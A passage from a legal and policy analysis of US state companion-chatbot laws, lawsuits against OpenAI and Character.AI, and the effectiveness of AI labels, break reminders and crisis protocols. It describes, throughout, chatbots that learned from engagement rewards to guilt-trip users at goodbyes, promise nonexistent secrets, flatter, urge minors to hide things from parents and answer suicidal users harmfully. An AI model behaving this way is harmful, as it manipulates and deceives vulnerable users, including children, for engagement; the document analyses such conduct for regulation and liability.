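The guilt trips fall under both states' goodbye clauses. The remaining issue is whether the firm took reasonable measures, which neither statute defines. In version A, it took none aimed at goodbyes. It could point to its model's general safety training, but that is a weak defence when the statute describes the behaviour and a few hours of test conversations would have revealed it. In version B, the firm ignored a tester's specific warning. The firm probably broke both laws in both versions, and the warning mainly makes the violation easier to prove in version B.

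If the firm tested the app and cut the share of goodbyes met with a guilt trip from 20% to 1%, the girl would still get three or four guilt trips a year. But a court might well accept that the firm had taken reasonable measures, especially if the firm kept monitoring the app.

The promises of a secret are harder to fit into either list because they don't simulate distress, and they appeal to curiosity instead of guilt or sympathy. In Washington, a regulator could call them statements "designed to" discourage breaks, but nobody designed them in either version. The regulator could better argue that Washington's list only gives examples. The general ban covers techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship", although the firm would dispute that curiosity about a secret is emotional in this sense.

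Oregon's law lists banned techniques but has no general ban. Its clause on rewards requires a purpose, which can be "maximizing the time" a user spends, and the firm trained its model on session length. The clause is easier to satisfy than the AI Act's "purposefully", because the firm wanted long sessions even if it never wanted to manipulate anyone. A user who sued would still have to show that an empty promise is part of "a system of rewards or affirmations", and that the firm's general aim was also the purpose of these particular replies. That argument seems weak for version A, but it would be more plausible for version B if the firm left the empty promises in because they prolonged sessions.

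### Who can sue, and for what

In Oregon, anyone who suffers a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact" because of a violation can sue. They can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and can ask for an injunction and legal fees.

The 15-year-old would receive about 73 guilt trips in a year (365 × 0.2). The statute doesn't specify whether each one is a separate violation. If it is, she could claim $73,000. But the operator's duty is to take reasonable measures, so the firm would argue that its failure to take them was a single violation, which would limit her claim to $1,000.

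Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general and private claimants can enforce. LexBlog notes that private claimants have no fixed minimum award. They must also show an injury to their "business or property", which would include a subscription fee but not lost sleep or distress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) suggests that fixed damages give people in California and Oregon a stronger incentive to sue. Washington's private right may be worth very little to a teenager on a free account, so the attorney general will probably have to bring the more important cases.

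### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's new Article 48 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features", and the New York State Senate's text includes no defence for having taken reasonable measures. Most are defined by the outputs they generate, such as outputs framed as the companion's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. The companion also may not use personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

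A guilt trip is an emotional appeal, so versions A and B both break this law, and so would the improved app that guilt-trips users at only 1% of goodbyes. The firm's best objection is that the statute refers to "design features", and nobody designed this one. That argument is weak because the statute defines these features by what they generate, not by what a designer intended.

The law is meant to protect children, but it also affects adults. An operator can provide these features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to check. Under the law's interim rules, a user's own statement about her age counts only if she says she is a minor. If an app merely asks for a date of birth, a guilt-tripping message sent to a 40-year-old in New York could be illegal. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*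 that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If each of the girl's 73 guilt trips counted separately, the maximum would be about $1.8 million for one user. A court can also order the firm to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, so the firm could lose its model.

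Injured users can't sue under Article 48, although the bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have let them. That version would also have presumed that a chatbot contributed to an injury if it had encouraged the user to harm herself. The final law is stricter on flattery, however, because it covers any flattery or sycophancy, whereas the original covered flattery only when the chatbot put it above the user's safety. Telling a 12-year-old that her unremarkable poem is wonderful might now be a violation. Gluck told Levy that such broad wording makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

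### The other states, and China

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The total still appears to be twelve in early December, since the major laws signed in the autumn came from California and New York, which were already counted. Michigan may be next. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists a Michigan bill that has passed one chamber, among nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

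Other counts differ because they use other definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) includes New Hampshire, Utah and Maine among the states that passed chatbot laws in 2025, but those laws aren't on the list of twelve. Arizona isn't on it either, because Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed its bill, HB 2311, in mid-2026 (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

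Most of the laws, like Washington's and Oregon's, require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation of minors. Connecticut's law, the most distinctively worded, forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's vetoed AB 1064 used a similar test. A firm in Connecticut can't rely on having tried to prevent a listed interaction if it could foresee that the chatbot might still produce it. If the invented app produced a listed interaction at 30% of goodbyes, it would obviously be capable of that interaction. The outcome for version A would then depend on whether the firm should have foreseen the behaviour, and version B would be very hard to defend.

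Rhode Island's law imposes no heightened duties towards minors. Colorado and Georgia require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. This matters for manipulation because a firm can't so easily avoid its duties towards children by not finding out which users are minors.

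The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Chatbot laws* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any public service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it sustains a relationship. A homework helper that acts upset when a child stops for the night could therefore fall under these four laws, even if nobody would call it a companion.

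In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive AI that combined an intent test with a conduct rule. Under the intent test, providers could not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. That clause alone would probably miss version A, since the firm's goal was long sessions. But the draft also required emotional companionship services to offer an easy way out, not to obstruct users who want to leave, and to stop promptly when a user requests it by button or keyword. An app that answers "goodbye" with a guilt trip or a promised secret would arguably break this rule whatever its designers wanted, and the rule wasn't limited to minors. Regulators often change drafts before adopting them, so any assessment of an app in China needs the current text.

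### Whether it makes sense to list tactics

A list's main advantage is that it is comparatively easy to enforce. A regulator in Washington can search the app's transcripts for goodbyes, read the replies and show a judge the ones that simulate loneliness. She doesn't need to prove significant harm, as she would under the AI Act, or find out why the model behaves this way. Engineers can also turn each clause into a test and run it before every release.

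Some clauses are much clearer than others. Reviewers would probably agree on whether a chatbot had asked for money to keep a relationship going, but they could disagree about what counts as "excessive praise". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Washington's clause on returning could cover ordinary reminders to continue a conversation, and that its clause on withholding information could be difficult to apply in families with conflict or abuse. For example, a chatbot that advised a girl not to tell her violent father where she was staying would be protecting her. The law requires only reasonable measures, which gives a court some room to excuse such a reply.

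There is also disagreement about which tactics these laws should list. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus told Washington legislators that their list omitted the most powerful technique, which is having chatbots refer to themselves in the first person. New York's original bill included "I", "my" and "me", but the final law dropped them. Pincus may be right that "I" makes a companion seem more like a person, but most chatbots use the word, so banning it would affect harmless products as much as manipulative ones. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes these bills as attempts to regulate loneliness and decide what a healthy synthetic relationship looks like. Legislators have little evidence so far about what makes such a relationship healthy.

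The most serious objection is that a model can learn a tactic that isn't on the list. The invented app already uses one, which is promising users secrets. If the firm trains the model not to guilt-trip users but keeps rewarding session length, it may make more of these promises instead. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift when they filtered one kind of harmful reply out of their training data.

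Suppose a firm cuts its app's guilt trips from 20% of goodbyes to 1%, while promised secrets rise from 10% to 25%. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a begging reply kept people 26 seconds longer than a plain farewell, and a hook about one more thing kept them 82 seconds longer. On those figures, the average time that manipulative replies add to each goodbye would rise from about 13 seconds (0.2 × 26 + 0.1 × 82) to about 21 seconds (0.01 × 26 + 0.25 × 82). The firm would have followed the clearest part of the law, but its app would keep children longer than before.

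Supporters of lists can answer that a law doesn't have to stop at the tactics it names. Washington's general ban might cover the promised secrets, and New York's attorney general can add features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. Both are advantages over Oregon's closed list, but the more a regulator relies on general wording, the less certain firms can be about what is forbidden. New regulations also take time, while a firm can release a retrained model within weeks.

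Legislators can also require firms to look for problems that nobody has named yet. According to Levy, California's September legislation makes chatbot developers assess the dangers a model poses to children, explain what they did to remove them, and let an independent auditor check their work. An auditor who compared how long children stayed after different kinds of goodbye would have a good chance of noticing the promised secrets, even if the law didn't mention them, while one who only checked the app against Oregon's list could miss them.

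## Suing under consumer protection and product liability law

Oregon's list of banned tactics may not cover a chatbot that promises its users a secret, but general American law has no such list. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices of any kind, and product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Neither has an exception for AI, as the privacy group EPIC stresses in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. By December 2026, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, mostly under laws of this kind, though these suits have produced far more allegations than rulings.

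### What each claim requires

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test depends on what the company intended. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the Act, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It usually obtains an order first and can seek fines if the company violates that order.

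States have their own versions of the federal consumer protection law, which often allow penalties straight away and let consumers sue. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a definition of deception very close to the federal one. Florida can also seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation. The statute counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the test is foreseeability rather than intent.

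Someone whom a chatbot has injured can also bring claims under product liability law and the law of negligence. The details vary from state to state, but the main claims usually work like this:

| Claim | What the claimant must show | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers | None |
| Unfairness | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | None |
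| Design defect | Injury from a design that is more dangerous than ordinary users expect, or whose risks outweigh its benefits | None, though many states count only foreseeable risks |
| Failure to warn | Injury from a danger that the company didn't adequately disclose | The company knew or could have known of the danger |
| Negligence | Injury from a lack of reasonable care | None, but the harm must be foreseeable |
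| Gross negligence | Injury from extreme carelessness | Conscious disregard of the danger |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement that someone relied on and that harmed them | The company knew it was false and meant people to rely on it |

### Why a learned habit can be a design defect

Someone of normal weight who is injured when a ladder collapses doesn't have to prove that the engineer wanted anyone to fall. A flaw in one ladder is a manufacturing defect, while a flaw in every ladder of that model is a design defect. A chatbot's habit of guilt-tripping people is more like a design defect, because it comes from a trained model that all users share. The company also chose the training rewards, the tests and the release date. A claimant can therefore call the habit part of the design, even though nobody wrote the guilt-tripping messages.

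Courts in many states consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The firm behind the hypothetical app built such a design itself when it gave 10,000 users plain goodbyes in its A/B test. A plaintiff could also cite Flourish, an app that used no manipulative goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

The company's best objection is that a conversation is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book, but it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. A chatbot's advice about mushrooms is a lot like the book's, but a tendency to obstruct users who try to say goodbye is easier to describe as a malfunction.

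Product liability also generally requires a physical injury or damage to property other than the product itself, and states differ on when people can recover for emotional harm alone. A user who has lost only a subscription fee would normally have to rely on consumer law. For this reason, private suits against chatbot companies have mostly concerned deaths and severe crises.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

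The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that the company's chatbots had fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

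In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech.

The ruling decided only whether Garcia's claims could go ahead if her allegations were true. Conway didn't find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and no jury considered either question. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle the case on undisclosed terms. Other claimants can cite Conway's reasoning, but it doesn't bind other courts. It is also hard to apply to guilt trips, because a begging reply is a character's expression, but the tendency to beg at every goodbye looks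 more like a property of the app.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his confidant, encouraged him to hide his distress from his family and helped him plan his death. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing to release GPT-4o before a competing Google model.

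In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said the full chat history shows that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards.

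The causation argument is serious. A chatbot can give someone a crisis number many times and still do harm in between, but the referrals make it harder to claim that the model simply pushed him towards death. The terms-of-use argument seems weaker, because product law generally expects companies to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents.

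A court would have to read the whole conversation, not just the most shocking lines in the complaint or the most reassuring ones in the defendant's answer. Other private suits raise similar questions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California has coordinated many of those against OpenAI in a single proceeding.

### From a federal inquiry to state lawsuits

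On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop their characters, and test for harm before and after release. The answers could reveal what the companies reward in training. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

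States have moved faster. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy laws. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on how the company keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Those records could be more useful than any of the complaints for tracing manipulation to its origin. OpenAI says it is cooperating, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

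### How Florida pleads manipulation

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant personally. The suit's ten claims include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes the product liability claims as the most consequential.

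Florida mostly presents manipulation as OpenAI's deliberate choice. It calls sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations" and alleges that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data, more paid subscriptions and a higher market value. As evidence, it cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites the chat logs of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

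These figures describe what the chatbot did but don't explain why it did it. People ask many questions to which the right answer is yes, and Brooks's conversations are an extreme case. Elsewhere in the complaint, Florida gives a different explanation, saying that ChatGPT imitates emotion "because it predicts that is how a human would respond". This describes learned behaviour, but in the next paragraph Florida calls the behaviour purposeful. Both could be true if OpenAI noticed what the model had learned and kept it because it was profitable, but Florida would need internal records to prove that.

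Florida's complaint also links Adam Raine's death, on weak grounds, to the sycophancy in GPT-4o that OpenAI admitted in April 2025. The admission concerned an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April, two weeks after he died. The version he used may also have been sycophantic, but OpenAI's post doesn't establish that.

Most of Florida's claims don't require proof that OpenAI wanted to manipulate anyone. The company can be liable if ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous or if its statements about ChatGPT's safety are likely to mislead people. The allegation of purpose matters most for gross negligence and punitive damages, and it probably makes the case more persuasive to a jury. Florida could have trouble with its fraud claim, because fraud ordinarily requires actual knowledge and the Florida Attorney General alleges in that claim that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT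 was unsafe for teenagers.

Florida also treats manipulation as deception by the chatbot itself, alleging that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language falsely represent it as having human characteristics. If a court agreed, a companion app's "I'll be lonely without you" could be deceptive even though nobody at the company wrote it. But a reasonable consumer usually knows that she is talking to software, and the theory would also cover nearly every chatbot, since nearly all of them use "I".

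Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that Florida asked the court in September 2026 for an emergency order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval and limit ChatGPT's interactions with minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the suit and this request as under deliberation.

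### The suits of autumn 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The suits share outside lawyers and large passages of text. Their main allegation, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement is titled *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

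Manipulation is a secondary part of the states' case against OpenAI. They present it as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages.

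Relying mainly on false safety claims is sensible because a state can compare what a company told parents with what its chatbot did, without finding out what happened in training. But a company can often fix a misleading statement by changing the statement. If OpenAI told parents plainly that ChatGPT might flatter their children and encourage them to keep talking, the deception claim would weaken while the chatbot stayed the same. The requests for product changes therefore depend more on the claims about unfairness or defective design.

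Texas sued later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in mid-November over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Fourteen months earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to the Raine case (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

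Oregon announced its own case against OpenAI on 17 November. The state is seeking $2.035 billion and accuses the company of endangering children and lying to parents about safety, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). It also wants stronger safeguards and alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon sued even though its companion chatbot law was due to take effect six weeks later.

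### OpenAI's replies to the states

OpenAI has answered the states mainly by pointing to its safeguards. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters in October that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would work with states on industry-wide rules. After Florida sued, the company said it knew pointing to such work would not bring a child back but it was committed to getting this right, according to Benzinga's *Florida Takes OpenAI to Court, Claims ChatGPT Endangers Users*.

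OpenAI can cite its later safeguards to argue that a court doesn't need to impose new ones. Those safeguards are a weaker defense against claims about earlier versions of ChatGPT, and a claimant might cite them to show that a safer design was possible. American courts often exclude evidence of later improvements when it is offered to prove fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. But courts may admit that evidence to show that a change was feasible if the company disputes this.

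OpenAI has a better answer to the charge of deliberate manipulation: in April 2025 it withdrew the sycophantic update within days, which would be odd if it had intended the sycophancy. The states could reply that OpenAI removed only the version that users found embarrassing. But that dispute is about intent. OpenAI's explanation that training produced an unexpected result does not defeat a claim that the product was defective and, if anything, helps to show that the defect came from the training.

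OpenAI also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This foreseeability defence is stronger when a user decides to attack other people than when a chatbot makes a user dependent, because the dependence comes more directly from chatbot behaviour that the company may have rewarded.

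### What the Meta settlement can and cannot establish

In August 2026, Meta settled claims by state attorneys general about teenagers' use of its social media. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and think the suits against OpenAI follow the same strategy, including accusing the company of manipulating users to increase engagement and collecting children's data without proper consent.

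The settlement shows that states can pursue such claims far enough for one of the world's largest companies to settle rather than risk a judgment. Companies whose chatbots are trained on engagement can learn from this, and other defendants may become more willing to negotiate. But the settlement didn't create a rule that designing for engagement is unlawful. Companies settle even weak cases to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the risk of a much larger loss.

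A settlement also doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it, and courts generally won't accept one as proof that the underlying claims were true, even against the company that settled. Social media differs from companion chatbots because a feed mostly arranges what other people have posted, while a chatbot generates the guilt-tripping messages itself. This makes it easier to hold the chatbot company responsible for the words, but a state would still have to prove that they caused harm.

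### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Winning a case is worth less if the company can't pay. Character Technologies was in bankruptcy by October 2026, and on 14 October a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings. Their investigation had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The states' allegations include that the company's chatbots posed as licensed professionals, encouraged children to use illegal drugs and told them to hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

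The company had recently restricted minors' access to some of its chatbots. In their notice, the states objected that these restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. They asked that any sale protect children and users' private conversations, and they reserved the right to challenge a sale or bankruptcy plan. The notice doesn't prove the alleged violations or oblige a buyer to do anything.

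A bankruptcy filing halts most private lawsuits against a company. Regulators can usually continue theirs, but they can't simply collect the money if they win. Suppose a chatbot company goes into liquidation with $20 million left after paying its secured lenders. It owes $80 million to suppliers and injured users, and $50 million in state penalties. American bankruptcy law generally puts penalties behind ordinary debts in a liquidation, so the suppliers and users would get 25 cents on the dollar and the states would get nothing.

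If a chatbot company goes bankrupt, its trained model might be one of its most valuable assets. A buyer would also acquire the model's learned tendency to guilt-trip people, and bankruptcy courts can often approve a sale free of many claims against the old owner. Requiring the buyer to retrain the model or keep certain safeguards could help users more than a large fine. States have a good reason to act before the sale, while a court can still impose such conditions. Insolvency also makes it more useful to sue executives personally, as Florida did with Altman, although a state then has to prove what the executive did.

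### Applying the law to versions A and B

Deception is the easiest claim to bring against the hypothetical app. A third of its manipulative replies promise a secret that doesn't exist. A state would argue that these promises are likely to mislead a reasonable user about whether it is worth staying in the conversation. The firm would call them harmless banter, which is plausible for a pirate character in an adventure story but less so for a companion that promises to tell a user something about herself. It makes no difference to the claim that the model learned to do this by itself.

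The firm's advertising could make the case much simpler. If its app store page promised a companion that "respects your time", the claim would be misleading in both versions, even though the firm in version A believed it.

The firm's state of mind matters more for penalties. The firm in version B knew about the goodbyes, and Florida could argue that the published audit should have alerted the firm in version A. If 5,000 Florida users received a false promise and each counted as one violation, the maximum would be $50 million in either version, but a court could impose less on the firm that didn't know.

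Guilt trips that contain no false claim fit better under unfairness. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a state following the federal test would have an easier task than a European regulator applying the AI Act. If the app had a million subscribers and the A/B test were typical, the manipulative goodbyes would bring in about 40,000 extra renewals a year, worth 2.4 million euros at 60 euros each. The firm would reply that those subscribers got a service they had chosen to pay for, and that anyone can close an app. The second argument could well succeed for most adults, but it is weaker for children and people who are already dependent.

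A design-defect claim requires a more serious injury. Suppose again that the goodbyes double a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of a mental health crisis, causing 100 extra crises among a million users. If retraining the model cost 500,000 euros and the firm also lost the 2.4 million in renewals, preventing each crisis would cost about 29,000 euros in the first year. Most juries would probably think that worth paying, and they might refuse to count the lost renewals, since users gain nothing from being guilt-tripped into paying. The result is the same for both versions.

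An injured user would still have to prove that the app caused her own crisis. Among the million users there would be 200 crises, and 100 of them would have happened anyway. The chance that the app caused any particular crisis is therefore 50%, just short of the usual standard of "more likely than not". She would need evidence specific to her own case, such as a chat log in which the app repeatedly talked her out of sleeping or seeing friends in the weeks before the crisis.

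The tester's warning matters most to claims of negligence and failure to warn. In version A, the claimant has to argue that a careful firm would have tested how its model handled goodbyes. In version B, she can show that the firm learned of the problem and neither fixed the model nor told anyone. That might also support gross negligence and punitive damages, if the warning or something else the firm knew made the danger to users clear. If the tester had reported only that the goodbyes were annoying, the warning would help her much less.

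## Whether the required safeguards work

Under most of these laws, a firm is in a better legal position if it took reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. But a safeguard can satisfy a statute without doing much for users. Nearly every companion chatbot law requires notices, though there is little evidence that they work. Changes to training and testing are more likely to stop a chatbot from guilt-tripping users, and most laws let the firm decide whether to make them.

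### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, they gave existing providers four extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but no extra time to comply with Article 50(1). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the invented firm could be fined up to 18 million euros.

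Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but a sentence in the terms and conditions is not. For AI companions, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are also likely to be necessary, because users may become attached or dependent. The chatbot must also identify itself as AI whenever someone asks.

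Required AI notices are meant to help people judge how far to trust a chatbot, but there is good evidence that they don't make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Views shifted by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. The shift was 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim of persuading them.

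The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The result agrees with *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans who read messages about public policies.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose worked much better, but a firm can only disclose what it knows. The firm behind version A of the invented app could tell users that it had rewarded long sessions, but not that the app would guilt-trip them. It is also unclear whether such a warning would work on someone who has confided in the same companion for months, since the experiment's participants had one short conversation about politics.

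### Reminders and breaks

Repeated reminders are meant to interrupt long sessions and keep users from becoming too attached. According to MultiState, most states with these laws require one every three hours, at least for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors. Most people will rarely see one, since participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged only a few minutes of use a day. A teenager who says goodbye after 40 minutes can get a guilt-tripping reply before even an hourly reminder appears.

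The reminders might also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Being told again that the companion isn't real could make an isolated person feel lonelier. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, reminders could encourage a suicidal user's wish to join the companion in its reality.

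This argument is based on earlier studies. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some regular companion users to receive these reminders and compared their attachment or distress with that of other users. Without such an experiment, legislators can't know whether the reminders help or hurt lonely users. The researchers also call for work on when reminders should appear and when they should pause.

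A break prompt may be more useful if it lets the user exit the app directly. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a design from earlier research in which a dialog interrupts an app after 20 minutes and asks whether to exit or continue. In a companion app, the exit button would let a user leave without saying goodbye, so the model couldn't reply with a guilt trip. OpenAI has added break reminders to ChatGPT, but its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) doesn't report their effect separately.

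### Crisis detection and referral

A crisis protocol usually has two parts. A detector, which may be a separate program or the chatbot itself, looks for signs of suicidal thinking. If it finds any, the app shows a hotline number or changes how the chatbot replies. The protocol can fail because the detector misses the signs, or because the chatbot recognises them but still responds badly.

Companion apps have done poorly in tests of how they respond to users in crisis. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an older test in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and over half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test between May and July 2026, described in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They used a language model to play six suicidal users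 in 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and another model to flag harmful replies. Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general assistants.

The assistants differed widely from one another. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 flags, about as many as the best companion configuration, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Even those two had at least one flag in almost half of their conversations. The suicidal users were simulated, and one of the Character.AI characters was a bully, which may have raised the companion average. But the gap between the safest assistants and the companion apps is too wide for that character alone to explain.

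*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 general models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user messages. The median model met 71.4% of the clinicians' weighted criteria. Models were better at noticing a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of those conversations the model still offered some route to human help, but in 5.5% it offered none. An operator who measures only whether a model detects a crisis would miss these omissions.

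It is less clear how much worse chatbots get in long conversations. Models scored 68.5% on Rein and colleagues' multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single exchanges, but nearly all of the multi-turn ones had just three user messages. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that a layered detection system did no worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in shorter ones, though many companion users reach 18 turns in one evening.

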